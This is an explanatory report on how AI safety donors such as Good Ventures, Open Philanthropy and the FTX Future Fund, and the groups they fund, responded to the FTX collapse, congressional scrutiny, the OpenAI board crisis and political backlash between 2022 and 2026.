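# How AI Safety Funders and the Groups They Fund Responded to Political Backlash, 2022–2026

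## The main funders, their grantees and the collapse of FTX

AI safety is work to prevent severe harm from artificial intelligence, such as its use in building weapons or the loss of human control over very capable systems. A small group of wealthy donors pays for much of this work, including think-tank papers, fellowships and lobbying that aim to change government policy. Several of these donors came to the subject through effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Between 2022 and 2026, this connection became a political liability. Over the same period, the donors and their grantees (the organisations they fund) changed their names, sources of income, allies and the places where they lobby. Some of these changes were responses to the backlash and others had separate causes, but the motives are often disputed.

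### Effective altruism and AI

The Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord founded the effective altruism movement, according to Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, a Fortune article about its critics. Many early followers gave to cheap, well-tested health programmes in poor countries. Some then took up longtermism, the view that preventing catastrophes such as pandemics, nuclear war or an AI beyond human control should come before more immediate causes. Human extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, so on this view even a small reduction in its probability can outweigh a large benefit to people alive now. AI also appealed to these donors because few other philanthropists were paying for work on its worst risks. They took an interest in policy because technical research reduces a risk only if AI companies apply it, and a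 law can require them to.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and critic of the movement, estimates that its donors have put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI. Roytburg lists four of them: Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; Jaan Tallinn of Skype; Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum; and Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Weiss-Blatt concludes that the field is a top-down creation. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, called the reality "more fragmented and less sinister". Both descriptions can be true, since the same few donors can fund hundreds of separate groups without giving them orders.

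### How Good Ventures paid for a grant

The largest of those fortunes belongs to Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who give it away through their foundation, Good Ventures. Their adviser, Open Philanthropy, began as a partnership between the foundation and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that it had directed more than $4 billion since 2014 to causes including AI, global health and farm animal welfare.

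Good Ventures had no full-time staff. It worked with Open Philanthropy to choose causes based on their importance, neglectedness and tractability (how much difference extra money could make). Good Ventures reported that in 2023 it paid $575 million in grants that Open Philanthropy had recommended and about $4 million in its other areas of interest.

Open Philanthropy described its grantmaking process to applicants. An investigator, usually the officer in charge of the subject, worked out a proposal with the grantee. This typically took one to three months and began with a phone call instead of a standard application. The investigator then wrote up the case for senior leadership, who could give "conditional approval". After that, Open Philanthropy sent a formal recommendation to Good Ventures or another outside partner, such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which ran its own legal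 checks and made the final decision. In 2023 the median US nonprofit was paid 25 days after the formal recommendation, but grants that involved lobbying could take months.

The partners funded over 99.5% of more than 3,500 formal recommendations, and most of the rest were cancelled at the grantee's request. The donors still had a say in what was recommended. Under an older internal rule of Open Philanthropy, at least 90% of a programme officer's grantmaking had to be of a sort that Tuna and Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-founder, could easily imagine supporting if they knew more. A proposal that Tuna would have disliked could therefore fail long before it reached the foundation. The arrangement drew little public attention until 2024, when Good Ventures withdrew from some causes that Open Philanthropy still wanted to support.

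### Tallinn's fund and the Future of Life Institute

Tallinn gives much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund recruits a panel of "recommenders", who judge applicants independently, and software called the S-Process combines their judgements into grants. Lightcone, the group behind the online forum LessWrong, built the software with the fund and says more than $100 million has been distributed through it in five years. Recommenders must recuse themselves when they have close ties to an applicant. Because the field is so small, about half of them have had to do so for Lightcone, which lowers the amount it receives.

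The physicist Max Tegmark, Tallinn and others founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014. It makes grants and campaigns on AI policy in its own name. It has used the S-Process for some of its giving. In 2021, Buterin made a very large cryptocurrency donation to the institute, which gave it funding independent of Good Ventures.

Most grantees lacked that freedom. One was the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that provides services to university research groups. According to its EA Forum entry, by July 2022 it had received over $7 million from Tallinn, over $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy, over $1.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $100,000 from Bankman-Fried's new fund. Nearly all of the money from these four funders came from two fortunes.

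### Legal forms and preemption

A grantee's legal form determines what it may do in politics. A 501(c)(3), named after a section of the US tax code, is a charity whose donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. It may lobby only within limits and may not support or oppose candidates.

A 501(c)(4) is an advocacy nonprofit that may lobby freely and do some election work, as long as elections are not its main activity. Its donors get no tax deduction, but it can usually keep their names private.

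A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it acts independently of the candidates. It must disclose its donors, but when a donor is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, the public filing can list the nonprofit without naming the people who fund it.

Preemption occurs when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress can use it to replace many state standards with one national standard, or to remove state laws without replacing them. The moratorium that Republicans in Congress proposed in 2025 would have barred states from regulating AI for up to ten years.

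### What the FTX Future Fund promised

For most of 2022, the field expected to have another donor on the scale of Good Ventures. Bankman-Fried's FTX Foundation launched its Future Fund in late February and planned to give at least $100 million, and perhaps as much as $1 billion, in the first year. Fortune (2022) reported that it had awarded $160 million by 1 September.

In a June progress report, FTX Future Fund (2022) listed 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Only $20 million of this was for AI, less than the $34 million for building up the effective altruism movement. The fund made the AI grants through an unusual system of "regrantors", more than 100 outsiders who each had a budget of between $100,000 and a few million dollars to award as they saw fit. Fund staff screened their choices mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, typically within 72 hours.

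| Channel, to June 2022 | All grants | Total | AI grants | AI total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31M | 60 | $11M |
| Open call for applications | 69 | $27M | 15 | $5M |
| Fund's own staff (AI figures by subtraction) | 25 | $73M | 1 | about $4M |
| All channels (rounded) | 262 | $132M | 76 | $20M |

A few of the AI grants were large, such as $5 million to the research group Ought for an AI research assistant. One grant funded policy work directly, giving the Federation of American Scientists $1 million for staff to work for three years on AI policy and the immigration of skilled workers. Many others went to students and people changing careers, often for less than $50,000. The fund's staff considered this a success because they would not otherwise have known about most of the opportunities that the regrants funded. It also meant that many recipients were new to the field and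 had no other funder.

### The collapse and the repayments

The fund's whole team resigned in an open letter on 10 November 2022 (Fortune, 2022), the day before FTX and its affiliates filed for bankruptcy. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner, MacAskill and their colleagues wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had committed to, but they gave no total. Some grantees had no other notice. Staff of an Indian education charity that was counting on several years of support told Devex, for *What will FTX's collapse mean for global health and development*, that they read the news on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site.

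Grantees also risked losing money they had already received. A bankruptcy estate, which gathers a failed company's assets for its creditors, can demand the return of gifts the company made shortly before it failed (a "clawback"). A charity may have to repay such a gift even if it has already spent the money on charitable work.

Effective Ventures made by far the largest recorded repayment among these groups. It was a pair of charities, one British and one American, that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, the careers adviser 80,000 Hours and other projects. The two paid the FTX estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, according to Effective Ventures' *EV updates*. The British charity paid $4,246,503 of that, according to *Charity Inquiry* (2024), a report by the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales.

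Lightcone had a harder time, because it had spent nearly all of its roughly $4 million by the time FTX failed. Its head, Oliver Habryka, offered the estate a large fraction of the group's remaining assets, but the estate refused and sued. Open Philanthropy declined his request for money to repay the creditors. Lightcone eventually returned about half of what it had received and spent a further 15% on legal fees. Tallinn and an associated company put $1.7 million towards the settlement, partly as an advance on later donations. Lightcone therefore expected to receive only half of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders would award it until it had made up $1.29 million.

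Other grantees settled on varying terms:

- The Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep AI systems to their designers' intentions, announced at the end of 2022 that it would return $1.25 million, Banking Dive reported.
- The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative returned all of its FTX money, according to a notice from BERI.
- GiveWell returned $625,000 in May 2024 on a grant of $1.5 million that it had already passed on to health charities.

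The estate also investigated FTX's payments to the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that had received at least $6.5 million in 2022. In October 2023 the estate asked the court for a subpoena to find out more, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). Grantees that had not agreed to extend the filing deadline faced the threat of new claims until it passed in November 2024, according to the forum post *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*.

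The damage to reputation is harder to measure. Two trustees of the British charity had held roles at the FTX Foundation or its Future Fund. The Charity Commission found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts of interest over the FTX money, and judged that the trustees had acted quickly after the collapse. But it also found that until October 2022 the charity had not required new trustees to disclose possible conflicts. A law firm hired by Effective Ventures found no evidence that anyone there had known of the fraud. That finding did not settle what people had heard about Bankman-Fried's character. Commenting on the letter from Beckstead and colleagues, a former employee of Bankman-Fried's trading firm wrote that they had been told that co-workers had taken their concerns to leaders of the movement years earlier.

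Effective Ventures then decided to break itself up by turning its projects into independent organisations. It said FTX's collapse had made the downsides of centralisation "much more salient". This is one of the clearer cases of an organisation itself linking a restructuring to the scandal.

### Greater dependence on Good Ventures

With the Future Fund gone, its grantees turned to Open Philanthropy. In November 2022 Karnofsky announced that Open Philanthropy would pause most new commitments in AI, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community. If FTX money stopped, he wrote, his staff would have to choose among many more applicants and fund a smaller share of them. The pause was also a response to a fall in Meta's share price, which had reduced the capital available, and to continued growth in the number of people seeking grants.

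Early in 2023 he published the result. His staff had ranked nearly all of their longtermist grants from the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX-affiliated funders, and compared the list with what they could spend each year if the money had to last 20 to 50 years. About 40% of Open Philanthropy's own grantmaking, by value, would clearly have passed the new bar, and another 30% would have passed under certain conditions. Open Philanthropy still expected its total longtermist spending to hold steady or rise, because so many good projects now had no other funder.

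No one has published a full account of the field's income before and after the collapse, so only a rough comparison is possible. Longtermist work received about 30% of the money that Open Philanthropy allocated up to the end of 2022. The same share of Good Ventures' $575 million in 2023 would be about $170 million, close to what the Future Fund had awarded in little more than six months. Longtermist groups as a whole had therefore lost a second funder of nearly equal size, though the loss was smaller for AI work alone.

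Other donors replaced part of the lost funding. Buterin and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb each gave Lightcone $1 million in 2023, but its annual budget still fell from $8 million to $3 million. Most grantees had no such donors and now had few other funders to approach if Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures turned them down.

The loss of FTX was the first of three shocks to the field:

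- **11 November 2022:** FTX files for bankruptcy, and the Future Fund's grants stop.
- **17 November 2023:** The board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismisses its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returns within days. Critics blame effective altruism.
- **January to May 2025:** President Donald Trump revokes his predecessor's executive order on AI safety on returning to office, and in May the House of Representatives passes the moratorium on state AI laws.

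## Congressional fellows and the OpenAI board crisis, 2023–2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the month FTX failed. Congress soon took up AI, but few congressional offices had staff who understood the technology. Open Philanthropy had already begun paying for experts to work in some of those offices. During 2023, reporters and then members of Congress began to ask what influence this funding gave Open Philanthropy.

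### Politico's investigation

On 13 October 2023 the Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Much of it concerned the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a small nonprofit that recruits people with expertise in AI or biotechnology, trains them for policy work and pays their salaries while they work in government or at a think tank. Bordelon counted more than a dozen of its AI fellows in these jobs. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first group of fellows and housed the programme until Horizon became a separate organisation.

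Some fellows worked close to the drafting of AI law. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators to lead on AI legislation: Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds and Todd Young, both Republicans. Each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who wanted the government to license developers of advanced AI, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI. Current and former fellows also worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

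Other fellows went to think tanks that Open Philanthropy also funded directly. RAND received $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend both grants at his discretion. Matheny had been the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Open Philanthropy gave CSET $55 million before it opened in 2019 and $42 million in 2021, which was nearly all of its funding.

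Bordelon also described links to AI companies. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, and Matheny had just joined the trust that helps oversee Anthropic. Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

Within days, Lazzaro wrote in Fortune that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence" (*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, 2023). "Covertly" was too strong, because Horizon listed its fellows on its website and Bordelon had used those listings, although it was harder for outsiders to see who paid for the fellows.

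### Donor-paid staff in Congress

Ethics specialists objected that a donor with views on AI law was paying people who could help write it. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Bordelon that fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, suspected that Horizon's role as an intermediary hid the connection to Open Philanthropy, and he called for full disclosure.

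Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he said that fellows and possible hosts interview each other, and that Horizon pays for one or two years if they agree on a match. The fellow and the host then decide on the work. He also said that Horizon refuses money from donors who want to use the fellowship to influence specific policies.

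Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said it had taken no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, even while it housed the programme. He and Zwetsloot pointed out that other organisations, such as TechCongress, also fund congressional fellows. The offices of Heinrich and Blumenthal said the senators made their own decisions.

Open Philanthropy's own documents complicate these replies. In August 2022 it wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, although it also said it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Another of its web pages listed drafting legislation among the fellows' likely tasks. Bordelon did not show that any fellow had written a provision at a donor's request, but a donor may not need to give instructions if a programme attracts people who already share the donor's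 concerns.

Critics also suspected a financial motive. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that licensing would protect companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which could afford to comply. Levine replied that rules for the most advanced models would impose costs on those companies and spare smaller ones. Moskovitz promised to give any return on his Anthropic investment to philanthropy. In 2025 he transferred the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

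RAND faced a similar suspicion. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of another policy network. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff members from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, said Alstott made that request because the draft was unfinished, and that RAND's rules prevent any funder from influencing its findings.

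### Long-term risks and present harms

Raji and other academics also feared the network would draw Congress's attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-written the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought Congress would focus on AI only once. He argued that if lawmakers focused on speculative dangers then, they might never get to the existing harms.

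Hiday replied that analysts could and should study catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI. Levine said that Open Philanthropy also funded many AI policy groups that did not share its concern about catastrophe. CSET said that it chose its own research projects and that some of its researchers had emphasised present harms.

Bordelon returned to the subject in late December with *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, in which an anonymous biosecurity researcher called the movement's arrival in Washington "an epic infiltration". Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, answered that focusing on catastrophic risks did not mean dismissing other research. He noted that critics had called Open Philanthropy's work on pandemics speculative before COVID-19, and that evidence about catastrophes is always limited because they have not happened yet.

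No one knows what Congress would have done without the fellows, so it is difficult to test whether one concern displaced the other. Some lawmakers noticed an imbalance. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman active on AI, said that very few of the groups lobbying him about existential risk also asked for rules on biased facial recognition.

Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher, said that her superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had pushed staff to frame problems as catastrophic to win Open Philanthropy grants. The centre replied that its work on large-scale biological threats long predated its first such grant, in 2016. Several other critics would speak only anonymously because they feared losing money from funders linked to the movement. Their claims are therefore hard to check, but their caution shows that a field's dependence on a single donor can discourage open criticism.

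### RAND and Biden's executive order

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful AI models to report on their training and safety tests. In December Bordelon reported that RAND staff had helped draft parts of the order. In *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (Schreckinger, 2023), he said he had also obtained a recording of a staff meeting at which some RAND employees raised concerns about the organisation's work on AI and its links to effective altruism. RAND maintained that Open Philanthropy's money did not affect the substance of its advice.

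Marek Posard, a sociologist at RAND, told VentureBeat that neither effective altruism nor its pro-technology rival, effective accelerationism, was "particularly helpful" for AI policy. But he said that RAND's diversity of opinion would frustrate anyone who tried to push an ideology through it.

Soon after this reporting, on 14 December 2023, six leaders of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) about research funding at its new AI Safety Institute (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research*, 2023). They did not name any intended recipients of the funding, but two people with knowledge of the matter told Politico that RAND was one (*Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*). In a footnote, the lawmakers cited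 a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as a worrying example of research without academic peer review.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

During this dispute, a crisis at OpenAI made effective altruism known to a much wider public. On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, after a review found that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications", as O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press. The directors added that this had made it harder for them to do their job, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman's Removal*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, resigned the same day. Most of the staff then threatened to leave. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him resigned.

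VentureBeat wrote that all the directors who were not OpenAI employees had connections to effective altruism. Helen Toner worked at CSET. Tasha McCauley was an adjunct scientist at RAND and a supporter of the movement. Adam D'Angelo had a looser connection, as a director of Moskovitz's software company, Asana. Karnofsky had also sat on the board, but he left in 2021.

The board's statement did not mention effective altruism or any danger from OpenAI's technology. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of a law firm's review, which attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. In May, Toner said that Altman had repeatedly withheld information from the board and that its members had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

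By then many commentators had settled on another explanation, that the directors had acted on their belief in effective altruism. Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist who had invested in OpenAI, publicly blamed that belief. During the crisis the directors had given no examples of Altman's lack of candour, while early press reports suggested a conflict over safety. The directors' links to the movement were easy to find, and Politico had published its investigation only five weeks earlier. A jury had also just convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The accusation persisted because critics already feared that people worried about AI catastrophe would use positions of trust to slow the technology down.

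The political effect of the crisis is hard to separate from that of the Politico stories. No one has shown that it changed a particular vote or rule, but it gave opponents of regulation a memorable example.

### Ted Cruz's inquiries

The critics Bordelon quoted in October 2023 mostly wanted more regulation of AI's present harms. In 2024 Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, used the same reporting to attack AI safety regulation. On 1 July he cited the Politico investigation in a letter asking the Commerce Department which of its staff were paid by outside organisations (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Three other agencies received similar requests.

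Cruz's main concern was the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets outside organisations pay the salaries of some executive-branch staff. Concern about the law extended beyond Republicans. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found in 2022 that the government lacked complete data on the law's use. Cruz went further and named Moskovitz as an example of how large AI companies were shaping policy from the inside. Moskovitz was an investor in one such company but did not run any.

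In September Cruz wrote to Matheny demanding an account of RAND's part in Biden's order. In the letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee also released, he cited McCauley's former seat on OpenAI's board as evidence of RAND's ties to the industry. He combined the funding issue with a broader conservative complaint that the Biden administration was using safety as an excuse to censor speech. Cruz wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies, although its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. He also described Matheny as a current trustee at Anthropic, though VentureBeat had reported that Matheny left that post at the end of 2023. RAND later told Fox News that Matheny had played "no role" in drafting the order.

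In late 2024, Cruz asked the Justice Department to investigate the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), he suggested that the centre should have registered as a foreign agent before lobbying American officials. Republicans won the Senate that November, and Cruz became the committee's chairman in January 2025.

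### What the grantees changed

Horizon defended its fellowship and kept it running, and there is little evidence that it changed how it disclosed its donors. It had removed the sentence about applicants' interest in catastrophic risks from its website before Bordelon wrote his article, but no one has given a date or reason for the removal. In October 2023 Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. The following month he told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon needed to raise money from a wide range of donors and had planned to do so from the start. The Chronicle named two other supporters, the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation.

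Tax records suggest that Good Ventures still dominated Horizon's funding in 2023. It gave $11.8 million that year, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, while Horizon had spent only $2.66 million in its first year as an independent organisation. The largest gifts recorded for 2024 were $7.5 million through the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million through Vanguard Charitable, according to the filings collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Both manage donor-advised funds, which let people give without being named in the public filing, so the original donors are harder to identify for 2024 than for 2023.

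It is also unclear whether Horizon chose host offices in response to the criticism. Two of the four senators Bordelon named were Republicans, so Horizon was already placing fellows with Republicans at the time of his report. By autumn 2025, the Washington Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and reported that the conservative Heritage Foundation had also recruited fellows. The Examiner did not say when Republican placements had come to outnumber Democratic ones. Horizon maintained that hosts directed the fellows' work. There is also no clear record that grantees hired more Republicans during 2024 because of the criticism.

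Several new policy groups did appear in Washington, but Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, described three of them only a week after Politico's investigation. At least two had started before it:

| Group | Start | Early funding | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute | Launched in August 2023 | Anonymous technology and finance donors | Political solutions to catastrophic AI risks |
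| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | First research in late September 2023 | Rethink Priorities, an Open Philanthropy grantee | Reducing risks from the most advanced AI |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Recruiting by 20 October 2023 | Its co-founder, Eric Gastfriend | Becoming a major influence on AI policy |

The heads of the first and third groups had both been active in effective altruism, and one was already distancing himself from it.

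The move into direct lobbying is better documented. The Center for AI Safety and the new Center for AI Policy both registered their first lobbyists in late 2023, and each spent nearly $100,000 in the last quarter of the year, according to Bordelon's *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying*. The Center for AI Policy wanted permits for high-risk systems, legal liability for severe harms and emergency powers for regulators to pause projects. By March 2025 it had reported spending $483,720, all on its own staff, according to Legis1, which compiles lobbying records.

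Unlike fellowships, lobbying left regular public records of who did it and how much they spent. Neither group gave transparency as its motive. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm, said that AI's risks remained neglected and that the technology was in danger of outpacing efforts to address them.

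## Avoiding the effective altruism label, 2022–2025

Few of the policy groups that came under scrutiny in Washington had effective altruism in their names, but many of the people who ran or funded them had links to the movement. After FTX failed, they had to decide how to answer questions about those links, and many chose to distance themselves from the movement. Whether this was sensible depends partly on how much the bankruptcy had damaged the movement's reputation, which the movement's own researchers began to measure within weeks.

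### Surveys after FTX

Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism gathered the first results in June 2023. He concluded in *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* (West, 2023) that the collapse had not changed attitudes very much overall. Most of the data came from Rethink Priorities, a research group that is also part of the movement.

| People surveyed | Date | Main result |
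|---|---|---|
| Members of the movement | December 2022 | Satisfaction fell by 0.5 to 1 point, to about 7.5 out of 10 |
| University students | November 2022 to February 2023 | 13 of the 233 who had encountered the movement mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried |
| Organisers of university groups | May 2023 | Worry about their group's image averaged 3.8 out of 10 |
| US public, then more educated and informed Americans | Before and after the collapse; February to March 2023 | About 99% of those aware of the movement did not mention FTX |

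The fall in members' ratings was larger than it looks. Jamie Elsey calculated in a reply to West that, of 951 members with ratings for both before and after the collapse, 43% gave a lower score for afterwards and only 4% gave a higher one. Over 30% of members said they had substantially lost trust in the movement's public figures or leaders.

Most people outside effective altruism had no opinion of it to change. Among Americans who had heard of it, attitudes stayed positive and may have improved. The exception was the small group who also knew about FTX, whose ratings were about 1.5 standard deviations lower. That is a very large gap, but the estimate was highly uncertain, and it compares two groups at one time, so FTX may not explain all of the difference.

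The surveys could have missed some of the damage. Interviewers asked students what they thought effective altruism meant and where they had first heard of it. As one reader told West, someone might think less of the movement because of FTX without mentioning it in answer to either question. The surveys also took place before Bankman-Fried's trial and its months of publicity. In October 2023, *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?*, an anonymous compilation of public measures of the movement's activity, found a "broad-based and worrisome deterioration". Both findings can be right, since members can become less involved even if outsiders' opinion of the movement hasn't worsened.

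### Officials, journalists and partners

Later research found that only about 2% of the public had heard of effective altruism. A random sample of 1,000 people would probably include no congressional aides or technology reporters, the people who matter most to a group that wants to change AI policy. Aides and reporters are also more likely than the average voter to know about both the movement and FTX, and people who knew about both gave the lowest ratings.

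West had heard that people working in policy were "unusually spooked" by FTX. He found this plausible, but guessed that they overestimated how much outsiders cared. When a reader asked about machine-learning researchers and the San Francisco technology scene, he said he knew of no plans to survey them. The evidence of damage among these audiences is therefore mainly personal accounts.

One such account came from EA Netherlands, which promotes the movement in that country. Friendly organisations had told its staff that they did not want to be publicly associated with effective altruism because the name had become a drawback with their own stakeholders, particularly in the United States. EA Netherlands did not identify these organisations, so others cannot check how many there were. But the account shows how an organisation may still admire the movement and avoid its name because a donor or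 a senator's office does not share that view.

### Experiments with other names

Rethink Priorities later ran three pilot experiments on how to describe effective altruism and its causes. In the first, about 1,400 US adults rated eight causes, each randomly given a moderate or a more controversial description. For AI, the moderate description was about making advanced systems safe through research and regulation, and the controversial one mentioned human extinction. Causes generally got lower ratings with the controversial description. The gap was large for factory farming and the welfare of possibly conscious AI systems, but close to zero for pandemics and climate change. Every cause tended to appeal more to Democrats than to Republicans, so milder wording alone might not win over a Republican office.

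The second experiment divided about 2,100 US adults into three groups, which rated names alone, descriptions alone or the two together. Most names did worse alone than with a description, mainly because more people answered neutrally. "Longtermism" did badly in all three groups, and "global catastrophic risk reduction" did fairly well in all of them. People rated "existential security" poorly as a name.

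In the third, about 1,200 UK adults rated names with descriptions attached. AI safety, pandemic preparedness and global catastrophic risk reduction rated highest. Effective altruism was only marginally lower, about level with action on climate change. Longtermism came last by a wide margin. Rethink Priorities estimated that, given a choice between longtermism and the next lowest item, "effective giving", about 70% of people would prefer effective giving. Users of the prediction market Manifold had expected different results, putting the chance that effective altruism would beat global catastrophic risk reduction at 67%, and the chance that effective giving would beat AI safety at 72%.

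The samples were large enough to reveal only fairly big differences. The results support talking about AI safety directly and avoiding the word "longtermism", but give little reason to think that "effective altruism" repels strangers. Raters saw the name either alone or next to a short, friendly description, whereas a Senate aide was more likely to see it in a Politico investigation or a story about Bankman-Fried's fraud.

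Groups could also avoid mentioning effective altruism by arguing from national security or child safety. Rethink Priorities did not test those messages in these experiments. A group's use of these arguments is weak evidence that it was avoiding the label, because it may simply find them convincing.

### "EA-adjacent"

Many people who shared the movement's ideas, worked for its organisations or took its donors' money called themselves "EA-adjacent", meaning close to effective altruism but not part of it. The habit began before FTX collapsed. Some members had long held that effective altruism was a question about how to do the most good and should not become an identity, and many people working on its causes in Britain declined the label before 2020. By members' accounts, the reluctance grew after the collapse. By October 2023, the head of one of the new AI policy groups in Washington was distancing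 himself from the movement.

Members disagreed about the reasons for this reluctance. One view was that it was a kind of trauma, in which people who had done nothing wrong felt responsible for FTX and assumed everyone else blamed them too, although most outsiders had barely noticed the connection. Others said they had left because the movement's leaders had let them down, which fits the loss of trust in the December 2022 survey.

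Another explanation for avoiding the label was that it was too broad. It applied both to people building advanced AI and to people who wanted to stop them, and a listener might know only one of these groups. One writer compared this to telling someone who has only ever met Mormons that you are a Christian. Some members also wanted to look impartial or feared the label would hurt their job prospects. One admitted that it was hard to tell which of these reasons motivated them, and that people tend to pick the most flattering one.

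"Adjacent" can therefore be an accurate description or an evasion. Comparing what a person said with what they had done helps show which it is, and this comparison is possible for Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude.

### What Anthropic's leaders said

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a New York Times podcast in July 2023 that he did not consider himself an effective altruist but was "very sympathetic to a lot of it". His sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, went further in March 2025, telling Wired that she was "not the expert on effective altruism" and did not identify with the terminology. It struck her as "a bit of an outdated term". *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026), a critic's account of the company's stock market debut, sets the two remarks side by side.

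In the same article, Amanda Askell, a philosopher and early Anthropic employee, said she had met effective altruists at the company, but that "it's not a theme of the organization or anything".

Readers who knew the movement found this bizarre, and critics replied with a list of connections:

- **Family:** Daniela Amodei is married to Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy. Their 2017 wedding website described them both as "excited about effective altruism". He joined Anthropic's staff in January 2025, which the company had not announced before Fortune (2025) reported it. Askell was once married to MacAskill.
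- **Giving:** Dario Amodei and Askell were the 43rd and 67th people to sign the pledge of Giving What We Can, a charity platform in the movement. He had also written for GiveWell's blog in 2010 about how he chose a charity.
- **Work:** He advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters while living in the same house as Karnofsky.
- **Investors:** Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried all put money into Anthropic early on.
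- **Oversight:** The members of the trust that helps oversee Anthropic included Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Kanika Bahl, who ran a charity that GiveWell had long supported.

An old donation or a marriage does not show that a company follows a movement's ideas, and an investor may not share the founders' beliefs. Robinson's seat on the trust is stronger evidence of a link to the company, because the trust could in principle exercise considerable control over it. But these connections are enough to make Daniela Amodei's claim that she is no expert hard to accept, even if she meant only that she did not want to discuss the subject.

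Askell's statement is easier to defend. She was describing the company, and she displayed her giving pledge on her own website, so she was not hiding her past. An Anthropic employee who identified as an effective altruist thought both quotations were misleading. The employee said the company was far closer to the movement than almost any other large firm, but much less close than the movement's own organisations.

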